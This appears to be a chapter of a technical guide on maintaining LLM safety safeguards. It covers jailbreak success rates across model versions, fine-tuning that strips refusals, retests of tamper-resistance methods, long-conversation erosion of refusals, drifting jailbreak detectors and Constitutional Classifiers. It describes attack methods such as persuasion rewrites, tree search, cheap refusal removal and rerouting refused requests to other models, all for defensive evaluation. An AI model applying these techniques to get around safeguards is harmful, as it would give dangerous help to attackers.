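Developers often keep old models in service because customers have built products around them. These models stay the same while attackers learn more ways to break them. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that the security group 0DIN tested jailbreaks it already knew on three Claude models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

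The figure of 11 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished. The comparison probably also favours Fable 5, because attackers had more time to develop methods for the older models. Even so, a customer who stays on Opus 4.7 is using a model on which well over 100 known attacks work.

The operator can withdraw each old version, add the current filters to it, or show that it couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. Evidence that a model is harmless can go out of date, because a model that could only describe a software flaw last year may be able to develop a working attack once someone connects it to a computer where it can run and correct code.

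Retiring an old model can create a problem for newer ones that use it as a fallback. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so if Anthropic retired Opus 4.8, it would have to choose a replacement. The replacement would probably be newer and more capable, so Anthropic would have to test its cybersecurity abilities first rather than assume it was safe because Opus 4.8 had been.

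The same model can also behave differently depending on who sells it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's API and Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud could run the fallback themselves. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry couldn't, so their customers had to build it into their own software. An organisation that buys one model from several providers needs a separate inventory entry for each.

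Some applications switch to another company's model when the first one fails. This keeps them running during an outage, but an application that treats a refusal as a failure will pass the harmful request to a second model, which may answer it. Anthropic's API reports a blocked request as a successful response marked as a refusal, so software that switches models only after an error won't pass the request on. Developers should check how every provider reports refusals and make sure that only outages trigger a switch.

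A developer can't stop users from taking a refused request to another company or running it on an open-weight model. How much this matters depends on whether the other model has the dangerous capability. If it doesn't, an attacker may still combine the two models by getting harmless-looking parts of a project from the developer's stronger model and asking the unprotected one for the rest. Tests limited to the developer's own routes would miss this, so red teamers should be free to use other companies' models, as they are in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

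## Retesting safety training after fine-tuning, updates and long use

An inventory of routes goes out of date when someone changes a model on it. Training the model further, compressing it or replacing it with a new version can change how often it refuses harmful requests. An unchanged model can also refuse less often as a conversation gets longer. The results of a safety test therefore apply only to the version tested, under the conditions of that test.

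### Why further training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to teach it a company's house style. It changes the same parameters that safety training changed, and the ordinary procedure does nothing to preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests.

A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. If so, the model can still write the harmful answer, and further training can undo the safety training just by changing how the answer begins.

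Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can also weaken its refusals. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a model whose developers had specially protected it against harmful fine-tuning. After being trained on 100 harmless examples, the model answered many of the harmful questions it had previously refused. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service could accidentally weaken its refusals in the same way. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, so each customer's version needs its own test.

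In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, says deliberately removing refusals from the open-weight models her team tested is "pretty trivial and low-cost." Making models resistant to fine-tuning wouldn't fully solve this. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations instead, at much lower cost.

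Compression changes the parameters too, and some methods delete part of them. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed refusals by deleting selected parts of a network, so refusals can depend on a small part of the model. Those researchers chose the parts to remove refusals, so ordinary compression may do much less damage. A compressed copy could keep its scores on general ability while refusing less often, so those scores can't replace a safety test.

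### Claims of tamper resistance

A tamper-resistant safeguard is one that is hard to remove by altering the parameters. Qi and colleagues retested two, both designed for open-weight models.

RepNoise, the protection on the model fine-tuned with harmless examples, trains a model so that its internal activations for harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other method, TAR, makes a model "unlearn" knowledge about weapons and then trains it to resist relearning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks tested in the paper. TAR's developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the parameters.

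Qi and colleagues first tested RepNoise with its developers' models, code and attack settings. The original tests had used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published results fell within the range they found, but at two of the three learning rates, the most successful attack made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

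The retest of TAR used multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and a third raised the model's score to about 45%. In the retest, the best of five runs scored above 60% for each of the three attacks, close to the original model's score. An attacker needs only one successful run, and nobody can see or limit the runs on an open-weight model.

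Small changes to the attacks, such as replacing the developers' training software with a widely used alternative, also made them more reliable. TAR seemed to work by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, so settings that kept training stable largely restored the score. Training on harmless biology text also largely restored it, which suggests that the model had never lost the knowledge.

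Scores also depended on how testers asked the questions. An early version of TAR scored about 25% in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored more than 45%. A later version fixed this but became too cautious about harmless biology questions.

TAR's developers reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of one approach on one dataset. Only two used the most effective method, which both teams found could get past TAR. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and two raise it to 60%. The average is 27.5%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker will use one of the two attacks that work.

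The retest covered two methods on fairly small models, so it doesn't show that tamper resistance is impossible. Qi and colleagues say both methods may still make attacks harder for some attackers. They advise developers to specify exactly which alterations a safeguard should resist. They advise evaluators to design attacks for that particular safeguard, repeat them with different random settings and check for side effects. They also recommend emphasising the worst result over the average. They suggest defining a safeguard's durability the way safes are rated. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

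### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training a model. This data filtering is separate from the filters that check requests and answers. A model can't reveal something it never learned just because it stops refusing requests.

According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), safety measures added after the main training have struggled to resist more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The effects of filtering the pretraining data last much longer. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 6.9-billion-parameter language model that took up to 10,000 steps to regain the performance it lost to filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that this would still cost less than $100 in computing.

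Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models with open weights, and someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. They then tested each model on tasks such as predicting the effects of mutations.

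In the largest model, leaving viral proteins out of the training data lowered the average correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for others. The effect grew with model size. Between the smallest model and the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on the rest. Developers can't assume, however, that filtering protects equally against every virus it was meant to cover. In a separate test of how well the largest model predicted missing parts of a sequence, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the loss.

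The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart after $47 to $79 worth of computing. This price covers only computing and assumes that the attacker has the missing data and the skill to use it. Restoring the largest model took roughly three to six times as much computing as restoring one with 650 million parameters, so larger models are harder to restore, but doing so is still cheap. AISI describes data filtering as effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases.

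Data filtering should last longer in a hosted model, because users can't alter its parameters unless the developer offers fine-tuning. It could therefore help keep an older model safe enough to use as a fallback, as long as tools such as web search don't supply the knowledge that was filtered out.

### Three versions of Claude

A model's refusals can change between versions even when the product name stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March, but GPT-3.5 answered more.

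In a larger and more recent comparison, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks.

Each of the three models faced 15,652 attempts across two kinds of attack. In tree search, the attacking model tries several wordings of a request, drops the weak ones and revises the rest based on the answers. In persuasion, it rewrites the request once without feedback, for example by adding a professional justification. A program flagged possible successes, and five judge models from different companies then assessed them. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four judges agreed.

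| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worse than even the older Opus 4.8. With this many attempts, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Fable models. Persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, which accounts for most of the gap.

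Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from giving no answer to almost half the attempts. Franco treats the empty replies as the model declining to engage, though a filter could also have produced them. When he counted only answered attempts, the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly disappeared. That comparison is also weak, because each model answered a different set of prompts and Fable 5 may have answered mainly the milder ones. The rate of harmful answers over all attempts is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much harmful help users can get, while the rate over answered attempts can help a developer work out why the overall rate changed.

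The results also varied by subject. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on criminal and economic requests, but under tree search its rate on child safety was 5.5%, down from 10.2% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 was much weaker than either on cybersecurity, with a rate of 9.24%, compared with 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. A single average would have hidden both Fable 5.1's improvement on child safety and Opus 4.8's weakness on cybersecurity.

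Franco also tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with fixed disguises such as encodings and split-up wording. These succeeded at most 0.17% of the time, although a simple encoding had often worked against GPT-4 in 2023. A developer that tested only with these old attacks would conclude that its models were almost impossible to break.

The choice of judging rule also changed the rates. For Fable 5, the rate was 4.45% if one judge's vote was enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the safest under every rule. Fable 5.1 was the weakest when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 was slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. About a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing before giving the harmful content, so a judge that read only the first lines would have missed them.

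### When the attacker changes with the model

The most serious problem with the comparison is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and with a different attacking model. He replaced a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen with a newer 27-billion-parameter one because the original was no longer the strongest available. The increase from 2.72% to 8.19% could come from a weaker model, a stronger attacker or both.

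Franco gives three reasons to think the difference in attackers doesn't fully explain the results. He argues that a stronger attacker should raise the success rates of both kinds of attack by similar amounts, but the gap was far larger for persuasion. A stronger attacker also shouldn't make Fable 5.1 look safer on child safety. Finally, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family.

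These reasons are weaker than they look. Persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, so a better writer could gain more there than in tree search, where feedback can improve even a poor first attempt. A different attacker may also be better on some subjects and worse on others. Models of similar size from different generations may not be equally skilled. In the first argument, Franco describes the gap between the Fable models on answered tree-search attempts as zero, but his results are 9.74% and 12.07%.

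Another change may have made Fable 5.1 look safer than it was. In its tree-search test, the attacking model also decided which answers to flag for the judges. The judges confirmed 94% of the flagged answers, compared with 60% for Fable 5, which may mean that the attacking model in the Fable 5.1 test flagged only the clearest cases and missed others.

Anthropic found a slight decline in Mythos 5.1, a closely related model, which gives some independent support for a real decline. Franco defends only the direction of the change, not its size. He could settle the matter by using the newer model to attack Fable 5. If the attack success rate rose to about 8%, the change of attacker would explain nearly all of the increase. If it stayed near 3%, Fable 5.1 would be the weaker model.

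The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacker in the same round. None of the results come from testing a full commercial service, where additional filters and monitoring would probably stop some of the attacks.

### Refusals in long conversations

Most of these tests measure a model's response to one request or a short series of attempts. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how models respond when a user keeps asking. They tested three open-weight models on one request for specialised medical advice and another about building weapons. A second copy of each model, instructed to act as a persistent user, kept pursuing the same aim. Llama Guard 4, a published safety filter, judged every answer.

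Depth counts the messages from both sides after the opening request, so depth 1 is the model's first answer, depth 11 its sixth and depth 101 its 51st. Up to depth 11, Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message and judged every branch, which gave 2,048 paths in each of ten runs. Beyond that there were too many branches to manage, so they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of answers that the filter judged safe.

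| Model | Request | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

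Each rate covers a single point in the conversation, but an attacker may need only one useful answer from the whole conversation. If 85% of Gemma's answers to the medical request were unsafe at depth 101, at least 85% of those conversations contained an unsafe answer. Repeated chances can't fully explain the pattern, because if every answer had the same independent chance of being unsafe, the share of safe answers would stay level at every depth, even as more conversations came to include an unsafe one.

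The experiment doesn't show that length itself causes the decline, because as a conversation grows, the user also repeats the aim, adds context and builds on the model's earlier answers. Salmani and Lewis suggest that once a model has made one concession, its own words may make further ones more likely. Consistent with this, they found that the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the model's answers kept getting worse. But they acknowledge that a user can still pursue a harmful aim through a harmless-looking message that refers to earlier parts of the conversation. An automated judge may also rate a late answer more harshly because of the hostile conversation around it.

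Further tests could show how much of the weakening comes from the conversation's length and how much from the model's earlier unsafe answers. Testers could make the harmful request after an equally long harmless conversation to isolate the effect of length. They could also replace the model's earlier unsafe answers with refusals and see whether its later answers improve. The results would help developers decide whether to limit conversation length, remove unsafe answers from the history, or do both.

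Two requests and one automated judge are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and larger hosted models may behave differently. The results are still a good reason to include long conversations in safety tests. At least two-thirds of the decline for each model and request had happened by depth 11, so even a test of six answers would have found most of it.

### A retest routine

Developers should retest after any change that could affect refusals, even if the version number barely changes. Customers could easily have assumed that Fable 5's test results still applied to Fable 5.1. Customers who fine-tune or compress a model are responsible for changes that the original developer may never see, so they need their own retesting routine.

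| What has happened | What to test |
|---|---|
| New version, however minor | All fixed and new attacks, on the old and new versions |
| Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | All fixed attacks, before and after |
| Compressed copy | All fixed attacks, on the full and compressed models |
| New system prompt, tool or memory feature | Fixed attacks and long conversations, with the new feature on |
| Publication of a new attack | That attack, on every version in service |
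| No change for three months | New attacks |

The three-month interval is a judgement call, and a model that could cause serious harm may need testing more often. Changing a filter also calls for a test, which the next section covers.

The fixed tests should use the same harmful requests, attacking model, settings, number of attempts and judges every time. They should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. For long conversations, the developer can record the share of safe answers at depths 1 and 11, and run a smaller number of conversations to depth 101. Salmani and Lewis also recommend measuring how long it takes to get the first unsafe answer and whether the model recovers afterwards.

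The developer should leave the fixed test requests out of training and keep a private copy of the old version after withdrawing it from service. Without that copy, nobody can later test the old version against a stronger attacker.

Other tests need regular renewal because attackers improve. At each renewal, the developer should add recently published attacks, a stronger attacking model and requests on any subject where the model has gained new abilities. For at least one round, it should run both the old and new attackers against both versions of the model. In this invented example, most of the apparent decline comes from the attacker:

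| | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| New version | 3.1% | 8.2% |

All four results together show that the new version is slightly weaker and that both versions need better protection against the new attacker. A developer with only the 2.7% and 8.2% results would instead conclude that the new version was three times as easy to break.

These tests needn't be very expensive. In Franco's tree searches against the two Fable models, about half the successes came at the first step, so a developer can run a short search after every small change and save the full search for new versions.

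Before testing, the developer should set the largest increase in the attack success rate that it will accept. It should then block the release unless the results rule out a larger one. If p₁ is the old version's rate, p₂ the new version's and n the number of requests sent to each, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is approximately

(p₂ − p₁) + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

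Suppose the developer sends 2,000 attack requests to each version and will accept an increase in the success rate of up to 1.5 percentage points. If 54 attacks succeed against the old version and 58 against the new one, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 1.2 points, and the release can go ahead. If 80 succeed against the new version, the upper end is 2.4 points, and the developer blocks the release even though the measured increase is only 1.3 points.

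With only 200 requests, of which 5 succeed against the old version and 6 against the new one, the upper end of the interval is about 3.7 percentage points, so the developer would have to run more tests before releasing the model. This rule prevents a developer from approving a weak model just because the test was too small to detect the problem.

The developer should apply the rule separately to each category of harm, so that an improvement on hate speech can't compensate for a decline on biological weapons. The most dangerous categories need the most test requests and the smallest permitted increase. In those categories, a single universal jailbreak should block the release even if the average rate has fallen. The developer should also block any version that fails the durability requirement, however it compares with the previous version, because several small permitted declines can add up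 to a large one.

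## Keeping filters accurate as attacks change

A developer can update a filter much faster than the model it protects. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the newest jailbreaks, but a developer can retrain a small separate filter on new attacks every week. Each update can also make the filter less accurate, by letting more attacks through or by blocking more honest users.

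### Choosing a threshold

Developers train a filter on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The filter gives each example a score between 0 and 1, and training moves the scores of harmful examples towards 1 and those of harmless examples towards 0. Once the filter is deployed, the operator blocks everything that scores above a threshold. Some harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about the symptoms of poisoning, score high, and some disguised attacks score low, so no threshold separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

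Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With an invented filter, three thresholds might give these daily results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 95 | 5 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 80 | 20 | about 100 | 44% |

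Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches four more harmful requests a day and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That would be a poor trade for a filter against insults, but possibly a good one for a filter against biological weapons. The table also doesn't show who sent the missed requests, and all five misses at 0.8 could come from one person with a jailbreak that works every time.

Anthropic set limits on false positives for its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters described later in this section. According to the first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, the researchers then tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed false positives on longer conversations to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points.

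One filter can catch more attacks than another just because its threshold is lower, so testers should set both to the same false positive rate before comparing what they miss.

### A detector left alone for nine months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers checked the labels of about 900 jailbreaks by hand, and these came mainly from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

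The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those that were popular or gaining votes. They attached a different harmful request to nearly every jailbreak so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

A detector with 3 billion parameters was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. A service that receives 100 jailbreak attempts a day would go from missing one every five days to missing more than five a day. The attacks had drifted away from the training examples, as also happens with malware detectors.

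### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label all new requests so the detector can be retrained on them would cost far too much, so Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method. People labelled only the first month of requests. Each week after that, the current detector labelled the new requests, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct, then trained the next detector. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period, at two false positive rates.

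| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels for training because the attacks changed slowly. The detector could still detect most of each week's jailbreaks, and training on those it detected prepared it for the next week's.

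The method failed when the detector started with too little data. With only one week of human labels, a detector retrained weekly missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.0% for one that was never retrained. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%. In both cases, retraining probably reinforced the detector's mistakes.

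The data may also make self-labelling look better than it would be in real use. Since 76 jailbreaks supplied 3,000 of the examples, each appeared about 40 times on average, and many "new" attacks contained text that the detector had already seen. The study also covers only single messages written by people, and assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who did know could send mildly disguised requests that the detector labels harmless, and the next round of retraining would reinforce that error. To catch this, an operator can have people label a small random sample every week and keep that sample out of the training data.

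### Looking for attacks that resemble nothing seen before

Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, for attacks that are too new for the detector. It looks for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording:

1. A moderation tool picks out conversations in which the model's answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
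3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends them to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the text as a universal jailbreak.

At a 1% false positive rate, this system missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, so it was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks. It did much better on two automated attack methods absent from the data, catching 51% and 79% of the attacks that produced harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. Weekly retraining had therefore kept the self-trained detector accurate on variations of known attacks but given it little protection against a new method.

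On a service with a million requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms daily, too many for automatic blocking. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. The system runs only after the model has answered, so the first successful use of a new jailbreak gets through. If an attacker disguises the answer well enough to get it past the moderation tool, the later steps never run.

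### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, rather than a collection of past attacks. The rules list harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, they list purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. Anthropic has a model without refusal training write requests and answers for each category. Other software translates and rewords these examples or recasts them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds harmless requests written by contractors and trains the filters on the whole set.

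When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks. This works less well against new jailbreak styles, because much of the variety in the training data comes from known ones.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions answered. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when graders required only half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a real service. A later version, with a longer list of harmless categories and smaller filters, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

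In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a deployable version of its filters for a week. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier for attackers than a real attack would be, because they learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the filters during the week.

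Further testing showed that the filters were weak when a request or an answer looked harmless on its own and its meaning became clear only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successive redesigns. The first uses one filter that reads each answer together with the request. The second saves money by having a cheap filter screen all traffic and send about 10% of it to a stronger filter. The third replaces the cheap filter with a probe of the model's internal activations, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger filter, and the final score combines both results. The probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch attacks that either would miss alone.

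In the table, a serious break is an attack that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Running costs are relative to the old design's, which is set at 100.

| Design | Serious breaks | Red-team requests | Breaks per million requests | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
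| One filter for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a stronger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The same post reports 87% fewer refusals, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase reported in 2025. But that increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. The newer paper gives a rate of 0.073% for the old design, and by that measure refusals fell by about a third.

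The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. At the old design's rate, 198,000 requests would have produced an average of 3.7 serious breaks. If breaks occurred independently, a new design that was no better would still have about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The tests also used different models and, in some cases, different questions and payments. The count of five for the third design in the table understates what skilled attackers can do, because expert testers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

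### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test uses attacks that testers collected before they tried the filter, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps revising the attack in response to the filter. In the fixed test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, and no single disguise worked on all ten questions. In the public demonstration soon afterwards, someone with a week to experiment found a universal jailbreak. The two tests used different sets of questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern more widely, with adaptive attacks bypassing defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

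Fixed tests are still useful for catching damage a developer accidentally causes when changing a filter, but they can't show how long the filter would resist a determined attacker. To measure this, testers need to know how the defence works, see its responses and have time to revise their attacks. Anthropic's first bounty programme met these conditions fairly well, because it explained the design to participants and let them resubmit after learning which answers had passed.

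The payments gave participants little reason to look for more powerful attacks, because they earned the reward once an answer had half the detail of an answer from an unprotected model. Many of the best-scoring reports succeeded by exploiting the automatic grader, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. Another apparent success came from a software fault that kept sending text to the user after the output filter had flagged it. People therefore have to read the successful answers so that a developer can tell whether to repair the filter, the grader or the software around them.

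### The safety margin on Fable 5

A safety margin is a set of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks anyway, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the margin for that model was much larger than at any earlier launch. At first, the filter blocked almost all biology requests, so Anthropic could release Fable 5 for other uses weeks or months before it had a more precise filter.

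Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced a narrower margin. The company had described harmless uses in more detail in the filter's rules, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5.

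A developer can reduce false positives by raising the filter's threshold or by retraining the filter. Raising the threshold lets through more harmful requests as well as harmless ones. In the invented example at the start of this section, moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts blocked requests by 89%, but the filter misses five harmful requests a day instead of one. Retraining can make the filter better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so protection doesn't have to fall. Anthropic retrained its filter and says it verified that the new one still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm). Anthropic's announcement doesn't include attack success rates for either the old or the new filter.

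The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new filter still catches dangerous requests, because nearly all the fallbacks came from harmless ones. Suppose five of every 1,000 fallbacks under the old filter involved a dangerous request. The new filter would produce 150 fallbacks from the same traffic, and those could include all five dangerous requests or none of them.

### Evidence that protection did not fall

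The simplest check is to send the same harmful requests and known jailbreaks to the old and new filters. The developer can then apply the approval rule it uses for new model versions. This would reveal an obvious mistake in the new rules, but like any fixed test, it can miss problems with attacks it doesn't include.

A second check is to review requests that the old and new filters treat differently. The old filter can keep scoring live traffic without blocking anything, much as Anthropic tested its probe-based design on a month of real traffic. Biologists can then read a random sample of the requests that the old filter would have blocked but the new one allows.

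The sample has to be large. If reviewers find no dangerous requests in a sample of n, the true share of dangerous requests is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a clean sample of 3,000, the share could still be as high as 0.1%, or ten dangerous requests a day if the new filter allows an extra 10,000 requests daily.

Ordinary traffic also contains few skilled attackers, so the most informative check is adaptive red-teaming. Two equally skilled red teams could spend the same number of hours on each filter, with the order or assignment randomized. They should concentrate on subjects that the old filter blocked and the new one allows. An attacker had to hide from the old filter that a request concerned biology at all, but may get past the new one by making the request look like a medical or educational question. If the teams find the first universal jailbreak much sooner with the new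 filter, narrowing the margin has weakened protection, even if the fixed test found no change.

Finally, experts should check whether many individually harmless answers add up to serious help with a harmful project. They should compare Fable 5's newly allowed answers with Opus 5's, since an attacker whose request triggers the filter already gets an answer from Opus 5. If Fable 5's answers are no more useful for such a project, the change has done little to weaken security.

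### Whether any set of filters can be complete

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has argued that no amount of retraining can make filters catch every harmful prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, presents a proof that any finite set of guardrails will miss at least one. The proof adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement.

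The proof treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev first shows that the prohibited prompts are infinite in number, because anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text. He then considers this statement about a prohibited prompt x:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true for infinitely many prohibited prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a search program could go through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs and output the first prompt for which the statement is verified. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 10,020 bits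 long. It would then output a prompt that the checker has verified no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

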